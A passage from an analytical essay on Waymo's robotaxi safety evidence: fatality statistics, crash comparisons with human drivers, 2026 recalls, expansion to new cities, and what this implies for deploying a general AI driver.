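A precise estimate takes much longer. To measure a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

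Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to its safety page, so it probably passed 300 million by September. That would be enough if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash, but Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The national average also includes rural roads and freeways, so it isn't the right benchmark for taxis on city streets.

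The formula also assumes that the same driver covers every mile, but Waymo combines miles from successive software releases and vehicle types. If Waymo had to prove the safety of each major release separately, even a fleet driving 15 million miles a month would need 20 months without a death each time. Companies and regulators therefore have to rely partly on evidence from simulation, inspections and less severe crashes.

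### The comparison with human drivers

Crashes that cause injuries are common enough to compare Waymo with human drivers much sooner. Waymo counts its own from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For the human benchmark, it uses police-reported crashes in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The figures below, calculated from its published differences and percentages, cover five metropolitan areas up to June 2026.

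| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human benchmark for injury crashes by assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower.

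Most of this analysis comes from Waymo's own staff, but other evidence supports it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than with human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared only with recent cars that have modern safety features, so old human-driven cars don't explain the difference. Understanding AI, a newsletter, examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and found very few that were Waymo's fault, the clearest being one in which a wheel came off.

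Companies with driverless permits did not all have similar crash records. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo's rate was lower than that of human ride-hailing drivers, while the rate for Cruise, a rival that also ran driverless cars there, was significantly higher.

The human benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That makes it the right benchmark for estimating how Waymo affects road safety now, but it doesn't show that the cars drive better than a careful, sober person. Analysts also object that the cars only use city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

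The evidence is also thin for newer cities. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 1.9. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. There is also little evidence about driving in snow, because the cities in Waymo's data up to December 2025 had very little of it. The service has since opened in Denver, where snow is common.

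### Four recalls in 2026

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down as it approached a flooded road but still drove into the water. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the company tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day. It then recalled 3,791 cars.

The next recall, in June, covered 3,871 cars. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents in which cars entered closed freeway construction zones. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a solution.

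The problem came back after the cars returned to freeways. In November the California DMV barred them from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* relays the department's account that three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to pass a Highway Patrol car that was holding back traffic. Days later Waymo filed two recalls on the same day, covering all 4,488 of its cars. It filed one because the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes.

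Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, so the recalls don't contradict its low crash rate on city streets. But its safety comparison leaves out freeways, so it is little evidence that the cars are safe there. An instructor can teach a new driver what a row of cones means in one sentence, whereas Waymo still had no final fix about five months after its first recall over closed freeways.

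### How much carried over to new cities

Waymo uses the same driving system everywhere, and opening a new city now takes much less time. The table compares the dates of roughly similar stages.

| Place | Earlier stage | Later stage | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | Selected riders, with a safety driver, April 2017 | Driverless rides for the public, October 2020 | 42 months |
| San Francisco | Selected riders, with a safety driver, August 2021 | Open to everyone, June 2024 | 34 months |
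| Dallas and Houston | Driverless rides for people on a waiting list, February 2026 | Open to everyone, August 2026 | 6 months |
| Denver, San Diego and Tampa | Preparing driverless rides for employees, July 2026 | First public riders, September 2026 | 2 months |

The stages don't match exactly, and the last two rows leave out earlier testing with a person at the wheel. Waymo announced its plans for Tampa in November 2025, so launching there took more than nine months in all. The fall from years to months is still too large for these differences to fully explain. Lighter regulation in Texas and Florida than in California probably helped too.

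New services also start small. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of about 100 cars and 50 square miles in Dallas, compared with more than 1,200 cars and 330 square miles around San Francisco. A service can then expand quickly. In October 2026, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of additional coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

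Even with a shared driving model, Waymo has a lot of local work to do. Staff have to map the streets, find depots and chargers, and learn the local traffic laws. Waymo's announcements describe a fixed order for removing the safety driver. First a specialist rides in the car, then employees take driverless trips, and then the public gets access. Freeways and airports need further tests, which Waymo was still doing in Dallas when it opened the rest of the service to everyone. Waymo also returns to testing with a specialist on board when it introduces a new type of vehicle, as it did with the Hyundai IONIQ 5 in July 2026. For its planned launches in London and Munich, Waymo has had to arrange insurance and claims handling with Allianz Partners.

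As a rough estimate, assuming a car with its sensors costs $100,000, Dallas's 100 cars cost $10 million, about a thousandth of what Waymo had raised by 2024. Depots and staff would add to this, but another city still costs very little compared with developing the first service. The saving comes from sharing the software, though, so a company that wants ten times as many taxis still has to buy nearly ten times as many cars, then clean, charge and insure them.

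### Two readings of the delay

Sceptics can argue that the ten years between the chosen routes and the first public driverless service were the normal time needed to turn a demonstration into a product. The car already drove impressively in 2010, and Waymo then spent billions of dollars on handling rare events, on equipment and on proving the car was safe. On this view, an AGI's owner should expect similar delays in any work where mistakes can injure people.

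Defenders of the claim can answer that Waymo never had a general core. Its early software couldn't learn what a hand signal meant from a brief explanation, and the neural-network revival only began in 2012. Part of the ten years was therefore spent building better driving software, which counts as developing the core rather than deploying it. A person needs only tens of hours of lessons to learn to drive, and can then drive an unfamiliar car in a city they have never visited.

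That reply is strong on learning, even though the lessons come after many years of seeing and moving around, but it is weaker on proof of safety. New drivers crash much more often than experienced ones, and we let them drive after a short test because each of them controls only one car. A regulator would probably want more evidence before letting software that drives like a newly qualified seventeen-year-old control 4,488 cars, since they would all make the same mistakes.

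Waymo's history doesn't show how quickly a general learner would have picked up driving, because nobody had one to test. It is better evidence about the requirements that would remain. A general learner would still need cars, depots, permits and insurance, and the figure of 300 million miles depends on how rare deaths are, not on how the driver learned. Better simulations could reduce the miles needed on real roads, but someone would first have to show that the simulations predict real crashes. The history is also evidence against the most pessimistic view, that every new place needs its own development project, because most of the driving skill carried over to new places.

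A more direct test would be to take a general AI system that nobody had trained to drive and give it a car, an instructor and 50 hours of lessons. If it then drove as well as a person with the same lessons, the defenders would be right that a general core can learn driving cheaply. Its owner would still need to collect evidence about rare crashes before running a large taxi service.
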